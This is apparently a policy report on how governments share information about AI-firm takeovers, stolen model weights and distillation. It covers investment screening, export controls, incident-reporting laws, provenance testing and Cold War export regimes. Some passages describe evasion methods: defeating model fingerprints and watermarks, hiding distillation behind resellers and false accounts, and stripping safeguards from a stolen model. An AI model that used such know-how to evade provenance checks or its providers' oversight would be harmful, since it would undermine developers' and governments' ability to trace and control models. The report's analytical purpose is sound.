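### How investment screeners share cases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some minority investments in sensitive ones. Under its control test, a large minority shareholder with enough votes or contractual rights can count as a controller.

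American law generally keeps what companies tell CFIUS confidential, but a 2018 reform lets the committee share this information with allied and partner governments if its chair authorises it. The committee may share only as much as national security requires, subject to confidentiality rules. The reform also required the chair to set up a formal process for exchanging information with these governments, including on particular technologies and the companies acquiring them.

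If an investor with hidden Chinese backing withdrew a bid for an AI firm in California and then bid for one in Munich, CFIUS could use this power to tell the German government who was behind the investor. But Germany has no right to see CFIUS's file on the investor and might not learn that it exists. CFIUS would have no file if the investor had gone straight to Munich and bid for a company without American operations.

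The European Union has a more regular exchange, under a regulation that has applied since October 2020:

1. A government that starts screening a foreign investment notifies the European Commission and the other member states. It names the investor and the target, and gives their ownership structures.
2. The others have 15 calendar days to say that they intend to comment. A member state may comment if it thinks the deal could affect its own security or if it has relevant information.
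3. Comments are due within 35 days of the notification. Requests for more information can extend this. The Commission may give an opinion, and it gets five extra days when member states have commented.
4. The government that is screening the deal decides. It must give the comments and the opinion due consideration, but it can approve the deal over every objection.

Other member states and the Commission can also raise concerns about an unscreened deal for up to 15 months after it closes. But they have to know about the deal, and a billion-euro takeover is easier to notice than the purchase of a ten-person AI firm.

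In December 2025, EU legislators agreed on a revision of the 2019 regulation on screening foreign investments. It obliges every member state to screen such investments in certain fields, including AI and semiconductors. It also covers purchases by EU companies that non-EU investors control. Under the 2019 regulation, a Chinese group can avoid the information exchange by buying through a genuine Dutch subsidiary. National governments still decide on each investment. Member states have 18 months to prepare once the revision enters into force, so the older rules still govern cases at the end of 2026.

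Both systems also limit how recipients can use the information. EU governments may cooperate with non-EU countries on investment screening, but they can use information received through the exchange only for the purpose for which it was requested, which would not normally include an American export-control case. Chip suppliers also do not learn through either system that a customer has a new owner.

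### Meta and Manus

Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as online research by itself. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, Butterfly Effect turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

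Chinese authorities opened an inquiry soon after the announcement. In April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered the companies to reverse the deal under its security review rules for foreign investment, according to *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* from the investment news site Barchart. Barchart also reports that in March China had barred two of the three founders from leaving the country. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

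Meta complied with the order anyway. According to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), by June Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to help buy the company back. On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since Meta acquired it on 29 December.

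Meta had announced the purchase, so governments did not need confidential information to learn of it. China also knew where the founders and the technology had come from. The press accounts do not mention any Chinese request to Singapore or the United States for help, and China had little need for it if two founders were within its reach. In 2025, the US Treasury had reportedly asked the American venture capital firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus. Moving the headquarters to Singapore did not convince either government that Manus was no longer Chinese.

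The reversal also shows why early notice matters. Meta had owned Manus for about five months when it put up the data barrier, and deleting user data and returning shares cannot remove what engineers learned from each other in that time.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is not an AI firm, but its case is useful here because one government tried to undo the effects of foreign ownership years after the purchase, and because some of what another government told the first has become public.

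The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, before the EU exchange existed. The later Dutch screening law applies retroactively only to deals made since September 2020. When the Dutch government intervened in September 2025, it used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. Its stated aim was to stop the company from moving operations to China, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

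The United States had already told the Dutch government about its own concerns. Court records released in Amsterdam in October 2025 describe a meeting that June at which American officials discussed the coming Affiliates Rule. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the rule would cover Nexperia too. The officials said that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure, and the records do not show how much the American warning influenced its decision.

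China responded by temporarily banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, which left carmakers short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, and the shortage eased. A separate Dutch court ruling that had taken control away from Wingtech stayed in force.

A year later the two halves of the company barely share information. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Dutch headquarters said it had given Wingtech and its auditor extensive information for their accounts, but had received no substantive answer to its own questions about the finances of its Chinese subsidiaries. An official in The Hague who asked Nexperia about its factory in Dongguan might therefore learn very little, even though the factory is formally Dutch-owned. ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que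 cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) reports that the Chinese subsidiary says it has built a local supply chain from design to testing, although it is still moving its existing products to that chain.

The courts have made the split harder to repair:

- In early November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, its founder and two Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam. Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion and rejects it.
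- A court in Dongguan barred six parties from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and its account relies on Wingtech's filing.
- The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China, Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports.

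The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, says the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026)).

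### Owners that officials cannot see

The buyer was known in both disputes, but a small cloud company with a few hundred AI chips may have an owner whom no foreign official can identify, because most beneficial-ownership registers are at least partly closed. The EU's highest court ended general public access to EU registers in 2022. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, but its purpose is to fight money laundering, so a foreign export-control officer has a weak claim to access. Companies in Singapore must report their controllers to the government, which shares the details only with its own public agencies. Companies in Hong Kong keep a register of their controllers for local law enforcement.

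The United States would have trouble providing ownership information in return. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their beneficial owners. If Singapore asked who ultimately owned a Delaware company that had bought servers, the federal government might have no record to send.

Governments could share less than a full register entry. BIS might ask Singapore whether anyone in China owns more than 25% of a named company, and Singapore could answer yes or no without identifying that person. A yes would justify holding a licence application while officials made a formal request.

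Even an open register can contain false information. A nominee is someone who holds shares or a directorship on behalf of another person. If a resident of Kuala Lumpur owns a cloud company on paper but follows instructions from someone in Shenzhen, the register shows a Malaysian firm. Singapore has required companies to report whom their nominees act for, but a smuggler who lies to a server maker may also lie to the registrar. Payment records are a useful check, as they were in Operation Gatekeeper.

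Investors can also stay just below a threshold. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Both companies are American, so the deal raised no question of foreign ownership. If a listed Chinese company made a similar deal for 49% of a foreign AI firm, its stake would be one percentage point below the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold. Investment screeners could still examine the deal under the control test if they had authority over the firm and knew about the deal.

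A company may be able to obtain an AI firm's staff and the use of its models without buying shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review this as a merger, and then cleared it. If a foreign company did the same to obtain a laboratory's researchers, the laboratory's shareholders and ultimate parent would not change. The main evidence would be employment contracts and work visas, which governments do not normally send to export-control agencies.

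Ownership may change again after officials approve a deal. A European government might approve the sale of an AI firm to a fund in Abu Dhabi, and two years later a Chinese group might buy the fund's management company. The firm's register entry would still name the fund. CFIUS can attach conditions to an approval and monitor compliance, but a chip supplier that checked its customer before the first delivery would have to check again to detect the change.

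CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS when AI chips change owners. The proposal would not cover the purchase of a company that owns chips, or of one of its parent companies, because the chips' legal owner stays the same. To cover those purchases, the requirement would also have to apply when the owner gets a new ultimate parent.

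## What happens when model weights leave without permission?

A company that buys an AI laboratory gets its model weights, but weights can also leave without the laboratory's permission, for example if an intruder copies them or an early customer posts them online. Officials and journalists often describe all such losses, as well as distillation, as theft. Investigators need to distinguish intrusions, leaks and distillation because they leave evidence in different places and fall under different laws.

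### Four kinds of loss

| Event | Example | Evidence | Main laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | An intruder copies an unreleased model | Login records, network logs, traces of the break-in | Computer-crime and trade-secret law |
| Transfer by an insider or affiliate | An employee or business partner passes on weights they had permission to use | Access records, personal storage accounts, contracts | Trade-secret law, contract, sometimes export law |
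| Breach of a licence on published weights | A company downloads weights and uses them for a forbidden purpose | The finished product and anything its makers publish about it | Contract and perhaps copyright |
| Distillation | A developer collects a model's answers through false accounts and trains on them | The provider's account, payment and request records | Terms of use; other law is unsettled |

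Insiders and affiliates can leak model weights without a break-in. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online, and other users noticed that it behaved like models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

Once a developer has published weights, it has little control over how people use them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said its terms forbade this, but it could not switch the model off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can run published weights on their own hardware, which makes it harder for the developer to see what they are doing.

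Distilling a model through a company's online service leaves the company with more evidence, because it takes a very large number of requests. But a thief who already had the weights could distil the model privately, and the developer would have no request records.

### The export control on weights

For 22 months, American export rules included a control specifically for model weights. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and gave it the classification number 4E091. It applied to the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models that have both civilian and military uses and whose weights the developer has not published.

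The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If 10,000 H100 chips each performed an effective 400 trillion operations a second, they would take most of a year to reach that number:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

The control had large exemptions. It did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could also send closed weights to most of the world without applying for a licence, though not to arms-embargoed countries.

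The rule reached beyond the United States in two ways. It included a separate foreign direct product rule for weights, which covered certain models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS also warned American cloud providers to watch for foreign companies that had a model trained through a US subsidiary and then received the weights.

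Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that when BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the agency's head told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations, and companies had to decide how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the data-centre controls, according to Morrison Foerster.

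Removing the licence requirement makes little difference to theft, because thieves would not have applied for a licence. It matters more for what BIS knows about lawful transfers. BIS would have learned from licence applications that a particular data centre abroad held a copy of a powerful model, which would be useful to know if someone broke in. But its records would have had large gaps because of the exemption for American and allied companies.

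### Laws that still apply

Some general export rules still cover weights. Unpublished technology and software remain under American jurisdiction, so a laboratory may need a licence to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction. Published weights generally fall outside these rules.

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation. It works better against break-ins than against insiders, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people entitled to open a file do not break this law by opening it for an improper reason.

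Trade-secret law covers insiders as well. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unreleased model's weights should qualify if the laboratory guarded them properly. American law can also apply to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if part of the offence took place in the United States.

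Distillation is a harder case because trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A developer could argue that learning from a model's answers is much the same. But the law does not allow people to obtain secrets by misrepresentation, so using false names and hiding locations would weaken that argument.

Courts have limited power over a thief or beneficiary who stays abroad, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes in discussing the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The Act allows the US government to impose sanctions for serious trade-secret theft. The government first used it on 24 February 2026, against a Russian national, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies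 and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding's prosecution shows how these laws apply to AI secrets, although he did not take model weights. Ding was a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres, including chip designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

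Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. A company document said that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google didn't know about his connection to either company. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

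Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, about 18 months after the first one, according to The Cipher Brief. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work. He resigned a week later, having booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts in August because the evidence of such intent or knowledge was too weak, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling depended on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until late 2023, months after the uploads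 ended. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he wrote in his application about helping China build computing infrastructure at an international level.

The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts.

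In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three Chinese entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified measures in response, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

American investigators had an unusual advantage because Ding stored the files in an account hosted by the company he was stealing from. If he had used a storage company abroad, they might have needed another government's help just to show what he had taken.

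### Who must report a theft?

No one seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading laboratory's closed weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a laboratory may not notice a theft and often has no duty to announce one. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had read OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and that the company had not told the FBI. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

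California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models. The EU's rules are the most useful for a theft that has not yet hurt anyone:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code for meeting duties under the EU's AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
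| When a loss of weights triggers a report | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the developer's systems | Unauthorised access, modification or copying that results in death or bodily injury | After the 2026 amendments, probably much the same as in California |
| Deadline | Five days for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
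| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| May it go to a foreign government? | Yes, to regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU | No foreign government is among the listed recipients | The duty is to report to the state; no foreign recipient is named |

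California's definition has a large gap. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it also sells in Europe. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not require the laboratory to report the copying if it has not led to death or injury. If the laboratory has signed the EU code, it should tell the AI Office in Brussels within five days. European officials could therefore learn of the theft while California's emergency office knew nothing about it.

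New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule that covered stolen weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even before any harm occurred. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's.

A report under SB 53 may also contain too little to help a foreign investigator. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items would identify the computer abroad that received the weights. California's attorney general or emergency office may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, federal authorities or appropriate state agencies. The federal government could then warn another country through its own channels.

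Other laws might fill part of the gap. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Both foreign governments and the thief can read that disclosure. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires cloud and data-centre companies to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The early warning lets officials begin work before the company has established what happened.

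### Recognising a copied model

A laboratory might discover a theft only when a suspiciously similar model appears. What it can prove then depends on whether it can examine the other model's weights or only its answers.

Comparing weights gives the stronger evidence. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed statistical tests for whether two models began from separate random starts. They compared 21 published models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every related pair. A second version of the test still worked after someone rearranged a model's internal parts or retrained individual layers.

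A thief is unlikely to publish stolen weights, so a test for theft may have to rely on the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only models' answers to check whether one derives from another. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models.

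Those figures would look worse in a search where copies were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are copies, the test finds 85% of them, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct alarms: 10 × 85% = 8.5

false alarms: 990 × 1% = 9.9

More than half of the alarms would be false, even though the test is rarely wrong about any single model. Such a test is good for choosing which models to investigate further, but a government would need stronger evidence to accuse another government.

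The owner's private records of the order of its training data can make the evidence much stronger. Models tend to memorize examples from late in training better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi and colleagues checked whether a suspect model's memorization followed the order of another model's training data. They tested more than 40 models adapted from known originals. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong match between unrelated models was around one in 100 million or less. The test requires the suspect model's probabilities for particular texts, which a commercial service may not reveal.

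A laboratory can also plant evidence in advance. A planted fingerprint is a secret question to which the model gives an unusual answer. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the text a model writes, and a model trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern. Both can fail against an opponent who expects them. Nasery and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and completely defeated several while keeping the model useful. Pan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that rewriting the training text or correcting the new model's output could remove an inherited watermark.

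Even a reliable match between two models does not show how the copying happened. In 2024 a team of Stanford students released a model that could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua University. Developers in Beijing had trained their own published model on non-public scans of the strips, and the shared ability helped to expose the copying. The students apologised. They had misused published weights without breaking into any system.

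A year later an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built one of its models from Alibaba's published Qwen weights. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models. Huawei denied the claim. The correlation is difficult to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score as high on the same measure.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

Most of the public accusations in 2026 concerned distillation. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so the pattern is easier to see when a company examines many accounts together.

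In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation, naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six companies extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

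The agencies say the companies used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, and spread the requests across several American providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. They advise American companies to compare records and to watch for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together.

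Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models using several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out in August and September 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have combined several versions, but the dates as written can't be right. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would probably have been allowed. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but a foreign government asked to act on it would have good reason to request the underlying records.

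DeepSeek had denied a narrower version of the charge a year earlier. When Nature published the company's paper on R1 in September 2025, its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had trained on web pages that might contain AI-generated text. Their statements do not address the later claims about other models and false accounts. In its October statement about the Ding sanctions, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to research, investment and open cooperation, and said it had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

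American companies distil one another's models too. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. The three agencies acknowledge that distillation is also an ordinary research technique. Whether a particular case is improper depends mainly on how the developer got access and what it had agreed to.

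The agencies suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could harm innocent customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can quietly move suspects to weaker models. If a provider wrongly suspects a hospital research group, the group could get worse answers and not know to complain. Sharing the suspicion with other providers could spread the mistake.

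### What laboratories share

The main channel between American laboratories is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. The threats include unauthorised access, so a member could use the agreement to warn the others about an attempt to steal weights.

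Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to use the forum to compare signs of distillation, but that uncertainty about competition law limited what they exchanged. The forum says little publicly about individual warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly members respond or whether members have ever used it to warn each other about stolen weights.

Laboratories also share information with governments voluntarily. Anthropic said in February that it had given technical details of the distillation campaigns to other laboratories, cloud companies and the relevant authorities. The agencies, in turn, shared information with laboratories in their September advisory. They marked it for unrestricted sharing, so security officials in Singapore and California could read it at the same time.

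When warning signs are shared without restriction, the accused companies can read them and change their behaviour. A more useful warning to an ally might name the accounts and internet addresses involved, but it would need a more private channel. The advisory calls for sharing information with allied nations, but only American agencies signed it. By comparison, agencies from a dozen other countries had joined an August 2025 advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

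### Why chip controls do not carry over

Because a diverted server is in one place, investigators can look for it, compare serial numbers and sometimes seize it, even months later. Stolen weights are harder to recover because the file can be copied. If there are ten copies, deleting nine still leaves the thief with the full model.

Copying is also fast. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of one billion bits a second, the transfer would take:

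8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

Reporting deadlines can help governments prepare for the consequences of a theft, but they are too long to stop the transfer. The EU code allows five days for a first report, and a thief could send the file 54 times in that period. The laboratory has to stop the transfer itself. If its systems allowed no more than 10 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing data a day, the file would take 100 days to leave, and staff would have a realistic chance of noticing.

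A laboratory may be able to contain a theft in the first few hours. If the thief has sent the file to a rented server and not yet copied it elsewhere, the company that owns the server could freeze the account. To request this, the laboratory needs to know only the destination address, the time and the amount of data. It can also send a hash, a short code calculated from the file, so the company can check for an exact copy without being sent the weights. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so this check works best before the thief has altered anything.

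If the server is abroad, police can ask for the evidence to be preserved before they formally request legal assistance. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, provides for this and requires its members, which do not include China, to keep a 24-hour contact point.

Some of the methods used for chips remain useful after weights are stolen. Holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes at least 13 H100s, since each has 80 gigabytes. These fit in two ordinary servers, so chip controls would not prevent a well-funded thief from running one copy. Serving millions of users would take far more hardware, and a cloud company that knew about the theft might recognise the customer. Tracing can also support prosecutions and sanctions, as it did against the companies linked to Ding.

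The laboratory would no longer see how people used its model. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because it runs Claude on systems it oversees. Someone running a stolen copy could remove the safeguards, and no one at Anthropic would see the requests. Governments would therefore need to know what the stolen model could do as well as where it had gone. If it was good at finding software flaws, for instance, they could tell hospitals and power companies to install security updates at once, even before anyone had identified the thief.

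## Which institutions exist or have been proposed for sharing?

A government that discovered a stolen model, a diverted server or a hidden takeover would have to warn others through arrangements designed for other goods. Some of these are standing bodies whose members agreed in advance what to tell one another. They differ mainly in who belongs, what members share, whether they must share it, who keeps the data, who can act on it and how a member can refuse.

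### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to Communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. It was not based on a treaty, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and they kept its work secret. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to give CoCom treaty status but dropped the idea. European delegates had warned that their parliaments would not approve, according to Tech Insider's *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*.

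CoCom divided its list of industrial goods into three parts:

- Members could not sell goods on List I unless every member agreed to an exception.
- They could sell goods on List II up to a set quantity.
- They could sell goods on List III freely, but the exporting country had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

Delegates met once a week to consider exceptions to the embargo. Each government could examine the item, the buyer and the planned use before the shipment left, and any one of them could block it. In 1978 members approved 1,035 exceptions, about half of them for the United States, the member most in favour of a strict embargo. No current body lets several governments review AI chip sales in advance in this way.

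The procedure depended on exporters describing their goods honestly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a majority-owned Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation, sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could cut quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computers and software that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told Japanese licensing officials that the machines were a simpler model, so CoCom's delegates had no exception to review.

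Accounts of the discovery conflict. In one version, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted CoCom, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The dates of the American warnings are clearer, because a CIA officer listed them in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article:

| Date | What the United States did | Response |
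|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1986 | Gave Japan a diplomatic warning based on intelligence | Japan denied the allegations |
| December 1986 | Sent a senior defence official, Fred Iklé, with fuller intelligence | Japan rejected the warning, using information that Toshiba had supplied |
| January 1987 | Announced its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris | Norway began a serious investigation by March; Japan issued another denial |
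| April 1987 | Press reports appeared and Congress took an interest | Japan opened an investigation |
| May to July 1987 | The House and Senate approved versions of trade sanctions | Japan admitted the violation and revised its export-control procedures |

In Japan, an admission came about a year after the first warning. CoCom could pass on the evidence but had no investigators to check it, and in 1983 its Paris office was short of staff, space and equipment, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*. Japan therefore had to investigate, and its officials relied on the answer they got from the company under suspicion. The meeting in Paris may have helped in Norway, but publicity and the threat of sanctions probably did more than the meeting in Japan's case.

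The CIA officer also describes a Defense Department official complaining that the agency should brief only what it could prove in court. Under that rule, the agency might have told Japan nothing in 1986. But governments can also dismiss a warning that falls short of proof. Japan did so again later in 1987, when the CIA found "strong but not conclusive" signs that Toshiba Corporation itself had sent microelectronics to Eastern Europe.

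In January 1988, CoCom's 16 members reaffirmed their commitment to the controls and agreed to shorten the list of controlled goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. The National Academies found that the affair had a larger effect inside Japan, which changed its law and administration and had a far more rigorous system within three years. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994.

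### Denial notices in the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with a wider membership that included Russia. Its members control exports of a common list of weapons and dual-use goods. They also send one another notices, called denial notifications, when they refuse an export licence.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), as amended in 2002, requires members to report export licence refusals for most dual-use goods in aggregate twice a year. For a sensitive subset, members report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Each separate notice should cover the item, the quantity, the recipient, any intermediaries, the end user, the stated use and the reason for the refusal, so a government could use one notice to warn 41 others about a front company.

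Those governments remain free to approve the same sale. If one of them licenses an "essentially identical" transaction within three years of the refusal, it must tell all the others, again within 60 days. Suppose the United States refuses a licence for a sensitive item on 1 March, so that its notice is due by 30 April. If another member licenses the same sale on 1 June, it has until 31 July to report it. The United States might not learn that the buyer had obtained the item elsewhere until 152 days after its own refusal, when the goods had already arrived.

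For AI chips, membership is a bigger problem than the delay. Only members receive the notices, which concern buyers in non-member countries. The membership list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) includes Russia but not Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates, and only India has joined since. If the United States refused to license a sensitive item for a trader in Singapore, Russia would receive the notice but the Singapore police would not.

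Wassenaar makes all its decisions by consensus, including whether to admit new members. A diplomatic source cited in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) said that China had never applied to join. Montenegro has applied, and its government says Russia has been obstructing new admissions for some time, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

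Russia has vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and a growing number of countries have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The arrangement still functions, and its members agreed on other updates to the list in 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

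The EU gets around the veto by having its member states confirm that they have accepted a commitment outside the consensus process. The European Commission then adds the item to the EU list. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the EU used this method in 2025 for chips of at least 6,000 TPP, including the H100. In November 2026, the EU added data-centre chips of 1,600 to 6,000 TPP with enough computing power per square millimetre.

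This gives more governments the power to stop a chip at the border, but it doesn't require them to notify each other of refusals, because Wassenaar members have to report refusals only for goods on the Wassenaar list. Within the EU, a government must consult another member state before licensing a sale that state has refused. Japan and the EU would need a separate arrangement to warn each other about refusals under controls that Wassenaar never adopted.

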